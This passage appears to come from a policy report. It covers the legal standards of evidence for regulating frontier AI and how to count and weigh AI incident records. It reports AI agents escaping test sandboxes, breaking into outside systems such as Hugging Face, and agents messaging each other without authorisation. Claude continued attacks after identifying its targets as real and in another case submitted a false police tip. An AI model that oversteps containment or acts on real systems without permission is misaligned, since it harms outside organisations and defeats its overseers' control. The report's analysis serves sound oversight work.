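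OSHA might have won the case if it had estimated the risk. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is an annual risk of about one in 90,000 per worker, or one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is not far from the figure Stevens thought might justify action. OSHA rejected the estimate and offered none of its own, saying that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. In 1987 it adopted the same limit again, this time with an estimate of the risk. An AI regulator in a similar position would do better to publish a rough estimate, with its assumptions, than to argue that no estimate is possible.

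In the decision, however, Stevens wrote that OSHA did not have to wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty, and that it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit, to check whether the limit was right. This supports asking for less proof for the example duty than for a restriction.

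### Lead in gasoline and the precautionary statute

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. All sides agreed that lead is poisonous in high doses, but they disputed how much lead from car exhaust added to what people already absorbed from food and old paint. Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove that exhaust lead by itself caused actual harm. Ethyl argued that the EPA had to show at least that harm was probable.

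The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976) rejected these arguments, five to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without damaging it, so an agency with the power to act against danger can act before anyone gets hurt. The majority also refused to set a minimum probability, holding that danger depends on both likelihood and severity, and that the probability needed to justify a rule is inversely proportional to the severity of the harm. Taken literally, this means that a disaster a hundred times worse than another needs only a hundredth of the probability to justify a rule.

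That reasoning suits catastrophic risks from AI, but it is easy to abuse, because a forecaster can offset any small probability by imagining a large enough disaster. The court guarded against this by requiring the agency to have a rational basis in evidence and not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

The EPA had combined three kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive:

- It calculated how much lead in the air, on top of an average diet, would raise a person's blood lead to a worrying level. Some parts of large cities already had that much.
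- Population studies compared lead in the air with lead in people's blood. They could not measure how much lead people ate, so the EPA relied on comparisons within one city or neighborhood, where diets were likely to be similar.
- Two small laboratory studies took account of diet, and their results closely matched the calculations.

The manufacturers relied on a study of seven cities that found very few adults with high blood lead, and the EPA replied that the study's methods were seriously flawed. The D.C. Circuit looked at the evidence as a whole and found the EPA's conclusion rational, without trying to settle the argument over the study. It added that it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead at all.

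The outcome depended largely on the statute's wording, and the lead rule might have failed on the same evidence under either of two alternatives. One was in another section of the same Act, which let the EPA start setting national air standards only for a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health. The judges read those words as requiring actual harm. The other was in a version of the fuel provision passed by the House, which would have required specific findings based on medical and scientific evidence. Congress dropped that requirement, and the court took this as a sign that the EPA could make a policy judgment about risk.

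The quality of the agencies' work mattered too. The EPA found a "significant risk of harm" and had evidence about the air city residents were breathing, while OSHA made no comparable finding about 10 parts per million. A regulator with a precautionary statute should still make a finding of significant risk if it can.

The D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the EPA's own reading of "will endanger". That part of the decision is out of date, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) federal courts decide for themselves what a statute means. A legislature that wants a regulator to act on uncertain evidence should therefore say so in the statute. Congress did this for fuel additives in 1977, when it replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger".

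### Two clauses for an AI regulator

Suppose a legislature created an office to regulate frontier AI developers. A clause in the style of the benzene statute might read:

> The Office may set a safety standard for frontier developers if it finds, on substantial evidence, that current practice poses a significant risk of death, serious injury or major property damage, and that the standard is reasonably necessary to reduce that risk.

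A clause in the style of the lead provision might read:

> The Office may set a safety standard for frontier developers if, in its judgment and after considering the available evidence, current practice may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public safety.

Suppose the Office wanted to make every developer cut its test environments off from the internet. Dozens of escapes show that current containment methods fail. But the first clause would require the Office to connect those failures to deaths, injuries or major damage. It might have to estimate how many escapes reach outside computers, how many of those computers control something dangerous, and how often a model would interfere with them. There is little data on the last two. The legislature could make this much easier by adding "unauthorized access to computer systems" to the list of harms, since that has already happened many times.

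Under the second clause, the Office could rely on the escapes together with laboratory tests and the trend toward more capable models. Companies would object that almost any capable model might endanger somebody, and that the clause would therefore barely limit the Office. Stevens had the same worry about OSHA's policy, because thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens. A legislature could meet the objection by limiting what the Office may do on uncertain evidence, for example by making its first restrictions temporary. The D.C. Circuit noted in the EPA's favor that it had phased lead down rather than banning it outright.

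Federal courts decided both cases. State courts would review a California or New York agency under state administrative law, but they too would start with what the statute allows.

### Precaution and proportionality in the European Union

European Union institutions must follow general principles as well as the wording of each law. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must suit its purpose, go no further than necessary and not impose burdens out of proportion to its aims. The precautionary principle lets institutions act before they have fully proved a risk. It began in environmental law, and Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, note that it now extends to public health and consumer safety. It is less clear whether it covers a cyberattack that an AI agent carries out without injuring anyone.

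The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed growth. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics from feed. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made.

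The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had first raised the concern. It also said a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a new study of live rats as evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied that the study added nothing new, but the Council went ahead with the ban.

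The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It ruled that institutions do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or serious. But they may not adopt "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", according to the judgment as quoted in *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana 2002). They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept, considering how severe the harm could be and whether it could be reversed. Antibiotic resistance is almost impossible to reverse, which made early action easier to justify.

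The court also found the ban proportionate. The Council had left four other feed antibiotics on the market, and it had described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research. In a companion case, the scientific committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. The Council could still rely on what scientists already knew about other antibiotics of the same class, according to the court's summary, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

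A rule on test environments would probably meet the *Pfizer* standard, because AI systems have escaped them and companies have described how. A cap on AI systems that design their own successors would be less certain to meet it, though incomplete data on that danger might be enough.

### What the Commission must show under the AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission several powers over general-purpose models, and each has its own test.

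| Power | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Too little information to judge whether the provider is complying, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Ask for measures to reduce risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93) | A conclusion that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
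| Fine a provider (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, including a refusal to cooperate |

None of these requires proof that a model has hurt anyone. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so in this respect it is closer to the American lead provision than to the benzene statute.

The threshold for an evaluation is especially low. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials may request access to a model, including its source code, if they state their legal basis, purpose and reasons. An independent scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending an alert, and the European Commission's *Recital 163* says the panel should be able to do so when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission can also start an evaluation without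 an alert.

The Act sets a more specific test for risk-reduction measures than for taking a model off the market, even though removal would usually cost a provider far more. In practice, the principle of proportionality probably raises the evidence needed for a recall. A provider facing one would argue that a milder measure would have worked, and the Commission would need an evaluation or something equally thorough to answer. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also follow procedural rules that took effect on August 10, 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these cover a company's access to the file and its written response to preliminary findings.

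### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against major American developers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by December 5.

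The inquiries concern incidents the companies disclosed over the summer. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that an outside testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. The Commission sent each company two sets of questions and received answers on November 24. It wants to know how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments.

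Nobody disputes that the escapes happened, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to them. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers reply that the Act covers only models already on the market.

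The official's argument has some support in the text, because the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accident well. The Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, in which the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could still answer that this duty does not apply to a model that is not yet on the market.

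To resolve this dispute, the Commission needs to establish when each model went on the market, what risks the developer had assessed before the test and whether the intrusion affected anyone in the EU. More examples of escapes would not resolve it. If a model was already on sale when it escaped, the exclusion for testing before release should not protect its developer.

### When experts disagree

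Courts in both systems avoid choosing between rival scientists. The D.C. Circuit would have accepted a decision for or against leaded gasoline, and the European court held that it should not replace the institutions' assessment of the science with its own.

The systems differ in how much freedom they give the regulator. In the United States, this depends on the statute. Under the first clause above, a regulator could side with a reputable group of experts who thought escapes were dangerous, but it would still have to show that the risk was significant. Under the second, it could act on the same experts' advice with less proof, provided it gave a rational answer to those who disagreed.

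In the EU, politicians generally decide how much risk is acceptable, but official scientific advice carries special weight. The Council could overrule its scientific committee in *Pfizer* because the committee had expertise but no democratic mandate. But the Council had to explain why it disagreed, and Segnana quotes the court as requiring that its reasoning be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". It also normally had to consult the committee first. The court excused the lack of a proper opinion on the rat study only because the institutions already knew enough to assess the study.

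If the AI Act's scientific panel advised that the known escapes posed little danger, the Commission could probably still restrict a model. It would have to answer the panel's advice with equally careful scientific reasoning, and a developer challenging the restriction would concentrate on weaknesses in that reasoning. In an American court, the developer would probably start with the statute's text and any findings the agency had failed to make.

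## Incident records: collecting, counting and weighing them

An opponent of the example duty would ask how anyone arrived at the "dozens" of escapes that the Governor of California cited. Answering requires deciding what counts as one incident, checking that each one happened, establishing its cause, removing duplicates and finding out how many opportunities there were for an incident.

### From reports to a count

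On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins it found. The European Commission later asked questions about them.

The figure of three comes from counting organizations. Counting runs would give six, because Claude attacked the same company in four runs. Any consistent rule is defensible, but the choice can change which developer looks worse. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure that its models had also got into accounts on four other services. If a legislature counted every outside service a model entered, OpenAI's one famous incident would count as at least five, and Anthropic's total would still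 be three.

A definition of an incident also has to specify whether near misses count. If it requires damage, a model that reaches the internet and then stops would not count, even though containment failed in the same way as in a damaging escape. For the example duty, it makes sense to count every escape and record any damage separately.

The best verification comes from someone with their own logs and no reason to protect the developer. Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion before OpenAI did, so outsiders can compare the two. Anthropic did not name the three organizations, so outsiders cannot easily ask them what happened. A legislature could note beside each incident whether the evidence is only the developer's account, or includes confirmation from the victim or a report by an outside reviewer who saw the logs.

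Many incidents have more than one cause. Anthropic points to the mistaken internet connection and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model do what people intend). But in all four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued the attack. An incident record should include both facts, because the mistaken connection supports a rule on isolating tests and the continued attack is evidence of what a model may do when that isolation fails.

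It is easy to count the same incident twice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents, three of which the company had already described in July, so adding the two reports together would give seven. Matching records by entry date would also fail. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, is dated September 1 but concerns events from April to July. Its AI-generated summary mentions a halt in AI training, whereas Anthropic's July account describes a halt in cybersecurity tests. Matching incidents by developer, model, victim and event date is safer, as is checking details against the original account.

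Finally, an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in about 47,000. In August Anthropic found the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, and it then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds without finding another as severe. Four in 481 million is one in about 120 million, which is about 2,500 times lower. Claude's behavior was the same, but the rate fell because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with breaking into computers.

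The right denominator for judging what Claude does when containment fails is the number of cybersecurity runs in which the internet connection really was open. If there were 6,000 such runs, six with a break-in would be a rate of one in a thousand. For a public chatbot, the number of users or conversations would be more useful. Comparisons over time might use model-months, where a model-month is one model in use for one month.

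### Two rules that failed in court

Courts have twice struck down rules made by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which sets federal safety standards for household goods, partly because of how it handled incident data. The hazards were much more familiar than escaping AI models, and in both cases children had been seriously hurt.

In 2014 the Commission restricted sets of small, powerful magnets that people arrange into shapes. If a child swallows two, the magnets can clamp the intestine between them and cut off its blood supply. The Commission searched a national sample of emergency-room reports and estimated that its rule would prevent about 900 injuries a year, saving $28.6 million.

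In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016), two of three Tenth Circuit judges overturned the Commission's rule on magnet sets. The Commission had based its injury estimate on 86 reports, only nine of which named a brand that the rule covered. It had found the other 77 by searching for phrases such as "magnetic ball", and said these injuries only "possibly" involved the magnet sets. The true figure could have been anywhere from 90 to 900 injuries a year. The Commission replied that it had probably missed some injuries, but its experts hadn't estimated how many. The two judges said they objected to the figure's uncertainty, not its size.

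They also objected that the Commission's data stopped in June 2012. By July, ten of the 13 largest distributors had agreed to stop selling the magnets at the Commission's request. Sales, which had totaled 2.7 million sets from 2009 to 2012, fell to fewer than 25,000 a year. Incidents reported directly to the Commission dropped from 52 in 2012 to 13 in 2013 and two in 2014. The Commission asserted that the earlier market was the right baseline but didn't explain why injuries would rise again without a new rule. It had also failed to consider how much teachers and researchers would lose.

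The third judge, Robert Bacharach, would have upheld the rule. Christophi reported in Courthouse News that Bacharach pointed to a survey of doctors showing a sharp rise in magnet injuries between 2008 and 2012. The Commission might therefore have won on the same evidence before a different panel.

The Commission tried again in 2022 and won in the Tenth Circuit's *MagnetSafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025). This time its main estimate included only injuries it could clearly link to the magnets it wanted to regulate, which numbered more than 700 a year and cost society $51.8 million. It put the doubtful cases, which would add $167.9 million, in a separate calculation of the most the rule could achieve. The rule would cost at most $35 million a year, so the clear cases were enough to justify it. The Commission had also asked companies for better cost figures, and the judges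 counted the fact that nobody supplied any against the challengers.

Advocates of the example duty could divide their list in the same way. If outsiders have confirmed ten of 40 reported escapes, advocates should base their argument on those ten and use the other 30 to show how large the problem might be. They should also publicly ask developers how many tests they run, since a refusal would help explain why advocates cannot give a rate of escapes per test.

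Regulators will probably also have to deal with falling incident counts. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If escapes become rare in 2027, a regulator that relies on the incidents of 2026 will have to explain why the improvement might not last. It could point out that a company can reverse a voluntary change at any time, or that other developers haven't made the same change. The magnet case eventually provided unusually good evidence on this question, because injuries fell while the first rule was in force and rose after the court struck it down.

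The Commission's other defeat was over window blinds. Young children can strangle themselves on the cords, and in 2022 the Commission in effect banned accessible cords on custom-made blinds. It had found 209 deaths and near-deaths from 2009 to 2021 in newspaper clippings, complaints, death certificates and hospital reports. It couldn't tell in 123 cases whether the blind was custom-made or a stock product.

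In *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), the D.C. Circuit readily accepted that window-covering cords were dangerous and that the industry's voluntary standard was inadequate. It struck down the Commission's rule anyway, partly because the Commission had never published the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits. Manufacturers obtained about a third of the reports, heavily redacted, through freedom-of-information requests, and received a summary spreadsheet only after they sued. The Commission said it was protecting the victims' privacy. The court answered that the agency could have removed the sensitive details and released the rest.

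Because the reports were secret, the manufacturers could not develop their specific criticisms. They suspected, for example, that a spike in injuries in 2009 and 2010 came from one type of shade, which the industry had already dealt with by changing its standard.

The cost estimate was also flawed. The Commission took its prices from two retailers' online catalogs, which listed almost nothing but stock products, although custom blinds can cost as much as $5,000 each. It calculated both its low and high estimates from these same low prices. The judges also found arithmetic mistakes, including a line that gave 54.4 percent of 134,867 shipments as zero, and they held that the 180-day compliance deadline was arbitrary. A state that estimates the cost of the example duty should get its figures from the developers who would have to comply, since other software companies may run very different tests.

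The blinds decision suggests a risk in relying on the confidential incident reports that California, New York and Illinois will collect. If an agency later used them to justify a stricter rule, developers could object that they had no chance to examine the evidence. State courts don't have to follow the D.C. Circuit, but a careful agency would prepare for the argument now. It could split its reporting form into a public part, covering the date, the harm and the kind of system the model reached, and a confidential part for trade secrets and security flaws.

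### Estimating what the lists miss

Incident lists are nearly always incomplete, but comparing two of them can show roughly how many incidents are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of animals in a wild population.

Suppose one list, compiled from developers' disclosures, contains 40 escapes. Another, compiled from reports by organizations whose systems the models entered, contains 30. Twelve escapes appear on both. The developers' list therefore includes 12 of the 30 incidents on the victims' list, or 40 percent. If it includes 40 percent of all incidents as well, the total must be 100, because 40 is 40 percent of 100. In one step:

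40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The lists contain 58 different incidents between them, so about 42 would be on neither. The estimate is rough because the lists are short, and a standard formula gives a 95 percent range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That is rarely true of serious events. If a model takes customer data, the developer will probably disclose it and the victim will probably report it. Events like this increase the overlap between the lists, which makes them look more complete than they are and makes the estimated total too low.

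A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Say there were really 170 escapes, ten serious and 160 minor. The developers' list has eight of the serious escapes and 32 of the minor ones. The victims' list has all ten serious escapes and 20 minor ones. Eight serious and four minor escapes are on both lists, so the totals are again 40, 30 and 12. The formula still gives 100, which misses 70 escapes. Doing the calculation separately for each group fixes the problem:

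- serious: 8 × 10 / 8 = 10
- minor: 32 × 20 / 4 = 160

This is a good reason to record severity from the start.

The estimate can also be too high. If one list covers only internal tests and the other mostly covers products in public use, few incidents will appear on both, however complete the lists are. Anonymous entries have a similar effect, because compilers may not realize that two reports describe the same event. If they matched only nine of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. The states' anonymized summaries will be hard to use in these estimates unless officials do the matching before they remove the names.

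No version of the method can count an escape that could not have appeared on either list, such as one that left no trace in anyone's logs.

### What a period without catastrophe proves

No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe as the state laws define one. Opponents of regulation can reasonably ask whether that record shows the risk is small, and the answer depends on how long the record is.

Suppose 25 frontier models are in use for a year and none causes a catastrophe. That makes 300 model-months. If each model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any month, the chance of getting through all 300 without one would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent. At any higher risk, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1 percent a month the 95 percent upper bound. A shortcut gives almost the same result, which is to divide three by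 the number of periods without an event:

3 / 300 = 0.01, or 1 percent a month

A monthly risk of 1 percent per model would mean about three catastrophes a year across the 25 models. A year without any is compatible with that risk and also with no risk at all, so an opponent can't cite it as proof that the danger is negligible. Nor can an advocate cite 1 percent as an estimate of the danger, because it is only the highest figure that is reasonably plausible given the record.

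A longer record would take too long to collect to be useful. The same 25 models would have to run for 100 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to one in 10,000 a month. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant and that each month is an independent trial. Developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a good record for older models may be weak evidence about the risk from newer ones.

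### The AI record

The public databases are better at showing the variety of AI harms than at counting escapes. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection set up by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports. It covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, not near misses or vulnerabilities, so it would have excluded a harmless escape during an internal test. The number of reports also differs from the number of incidents, because one event can produce many news stories.

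The confidential reports under SB 53 should be more consistent, since developers file them under a legal definition. But that definition leaves out many escapes, so low numbers in the state's yearly summaries would not mean that few escapes had happened. Ziosi and colleagues list triaging incident information as one of the choices California makes in carrying out the law, and say the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

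Until those summaries appear, the companies' own accounts are the most detailed evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained login details for its internal messaging platform and a limited amount of private data. The models also got into a Modal customer's application and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and the harm it described was intrusions, exposed data and repair work.

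Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company made the connection the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21. But in late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity, fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing. The people in charge of that response did not know the significance of the earlier signs. OpenAI took two days to disclose its involvement if discovery means the July 19 alert, and about eight weeks if it means the first signs, so a reporting deadline needs a clear definition of discovery.

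OpenAI's account is stronger evidence than a company's word alone. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behavior. OpenAI also admitted failures that it had good reason to play down. Its description of the incident as "unprecedented" deserves a little more caution, because an AI company may benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

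The worst harm in Anthropic's July incidents was to a company whose database Claude entered, gaining access to several hundred rows of live data and taking login details. Claude also took login details from a security company and broke into a third organization's application. Anthropic discovered all three incidents itself, about three months after the earliest. The two organizations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so a record that relied on victims' reports would have missed those incidents.

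Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers milder cases on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, submitted government forms it should not have, and got free access to data that public bodies charge for. Anthropic judged the real-world effect "minimal". It withheld most of the organizations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't check that judgment in most cases.

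On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, and the police learned of it on October 7, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police found the tip in their records and confirmed that the website had marked it as spam and never passed it on. They still objected to an AI system posing as someone who knew about a killing, and they called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

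The company and the police can both be right, because one described what the tip did and the other what it could have done. An incident record should have separate entries for actual and potential harm. The example duty to report models that act "outside the test environment" might not cover this case, because Claude was already working on real websites and its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. A legislature that wants reports of false police tips would also have to mention unauthorized actions on outside systems.

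The table sets out the delays, with all dates in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 19, with early signs in late May | July 20 or 21 | July 16, by Hugging Face |
| Claude at three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27, reaching two of the three | July 30, by Anthropic |
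| Claude at a fourth organization | January | August | By September 9 | September 9, by Anthropic |
| Claude and the Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9, by Anthropic and the police |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the July incidents. It then informed the organizations within three days and the public within six. Earlier and more thorough searches of the transcripts would have shortened the delay, while shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference.

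### Companies that look harder find more

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching for them, and the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR to review. A developer that never searched its transcripts could truthfully say it knew of no incidents. The objection to rules based on incident counts is that they punish the most careful developers, because the counts reflect how hard a company looks as much as how its models behave.

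The objection is correct for comparisons between companies. Nobody can conclude from the public record that Claude escapes more often than the models of a developer that has published nothing. The objection also seriously weakens claims that escapes are becoming more common. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI then improved its own monitoring to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. Some of the increase in known incidents during 2026 must have come from this extra searching.

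A trend is more convincing when researchers apply the same search throughout. OpenAI monitored one of the training runs that produced the model chiefly responsible for the intrusion in this way, and found that severe forms of unauthorized communication between agents became more frequent as training went on. That is evidence of a real change in behavior, though only within one run.

The objection is much weaker against the claim that escapes happen at all, because a thorough search can't create a break-in that never took place. The example duty depends mainly on showing that there are incidents to report.

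Companies would be easier to compare if they published how they searched for incidents along with what they found. In its wider review, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents again. A developer that reports no incidents should have to give similar figures. If it checked only 1,000 runs, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its incident rate at 3 in 1,000, which is about 140 times the rate in Anthropic's first search.

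Legislators can also separately count the incidents that outsiders discover, since those discoveries don't depend on the developer's diligence. Hugging Face found one, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. But outsiders miss a lot, as the organizations in Anthropic's July review did.

Requiring every developer to search is the most complete reply. A duty to report only what a company discovers gives it a reason not to look, especially when a discovery could lead to a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. The example duty would produce better evidence if it also required developers to keep transcripts of their tests, search them to a minimum standard and state how many they had checked. Penalties should apply to developers that fail to search or report, not simply to those that report the most incidents.

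## Surveys, testimony and case studies

Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down, so legislators who want to know how many employees saw trouble and said nothing have to ask employees. A survey can show how common an experience or a belief is. Testimony can show that something happened and how. A case study can show how one event led to another in a single episode, but not how often that happens.

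### The survey that saved a Florida rule

In 1990 Florida barred personal injury lawyers from soliciting accident victims or their families by mail for 30 days after the accident. A lawyer and his referral service, Went For It, sued. The rule restricted commercial speech, so the Florida Bar, which had proposed it, had to meet the same intermediate test that the state's accountancy board had failed in *Edenfield v. Fane*.

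The Bar had prepared much better than the accountants. It began a two-year study of lawyers' advertising in 1987, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Florida Bar v. Went for It, Inc*, and it held hearings, commissioned surveys and collected public comments. It later gave the trial court a 106-page summary. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc* (1995) repeats the main figures:

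- Lawyers were mailing 700,000 letters a year in Florida to find clients, 40 percent of them to accident victims or survivors.
- Of the Florida adults surveyed, 54 percent said that contacting people about an accident violated their privacy.
- In a random sample of people who had received lawyers' letters, 45 percent thought the letters were meant to exploit "gullible or unstable people", and 24 percent said the letters had made them angry.
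- Among the same recipients, 27 percent said the letters had lowered their regard for lawyers and the courts.

The summary also quoted newspaper editorials and many pages of complaints. One man had received a letter shortly after an accident that injured him and killed his fiancée. Another complained that his nephew's family had received a letter on the day of the nephew's funeral.

Five justices upheld the rule. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor found the statistics and anecdotes sufficient, and she stressed that the challengers had offered nothing against them except an assertion that the rule had no factual basis. She refused to require "a surfeit of background information" with the data. The ban also lasted only 30 days and left lawyers free to advertise in other ways, which counted in the rule's favor.

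Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four justices, called the same material "noteworthy for its incompetence". The summary did not include the surveys themselves, said little about sample sizes or how the researchers chose people, and did not explain their methods. Most of the studies it described were about television and phone-book advertising. Kennedy found 34 pages that arguably dealt with letters, and only two of those pages summarized a study of what Floridians thought of such letters. When a justice asked what a typical victim received in the mail, the Bar's lawyer didn't know.

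Kennedy made the stronger argument about research methods, but the Bar won by one vote, partly because nobody had commissioned a competing survey or hired an expert to critique the Bar's. Frontier AI developers can afford to do both. A state that relies on a survey about AI should publish the questionnaire, the sample, the number of people who didn't answer and the results that didn't help its case.

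The Florida survey also had an advantage that most AI surveys lack. The harm was distress and a loss of respect for lawyers, so asking people how they felt measured the harm itself. Asking voters whether they fear AI doesn't measure how dangerous it is. (The Supreme Court has also relied on a labor survey, in *Hibbs*, and rejected a collection of anecdotes, in *Garrett*, when the evidence concerned state governments.)

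### What AI surveys measure

Public polls measure opinion. Fortune (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 26 percent of registered US voters had a positive view of AI and 46 percent a negative one. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 48 percent felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent felt optimistic or excited. Neither result shows support for any particular rule, because someone can dislike AI and still oppose regulating it. An AP-NORC poll mentioned in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* comes a little closer to showing such support, finding that most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

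Even a poll about a specific rule would be weak evidence of harm. The California Report notes that in 1984, 65 percent of Americans opposed laws requiring people to wear seat belts, which by a federal estimate have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Legislators can use polls to judge whether a law has public support, but they need other evidence to show that it addresses a real danger.

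AI researchers know more about the technology than most people, but a survey of their views on risk is still a collection of forecasts. In one of the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues heard from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Other respondents estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. A lawyer could use the discrepancy against any legislature that put one of these numbers in its findings. The answers also date from 2023, before the escapes of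 2026.

Surveys of AI company staff can provide more direct evidence of harm, because staff can report things that happened to them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 percent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent feared losing equity. This is evidence of harm for a whistleblower law, since a company can't fix a problem that its staff are afraid to mention.

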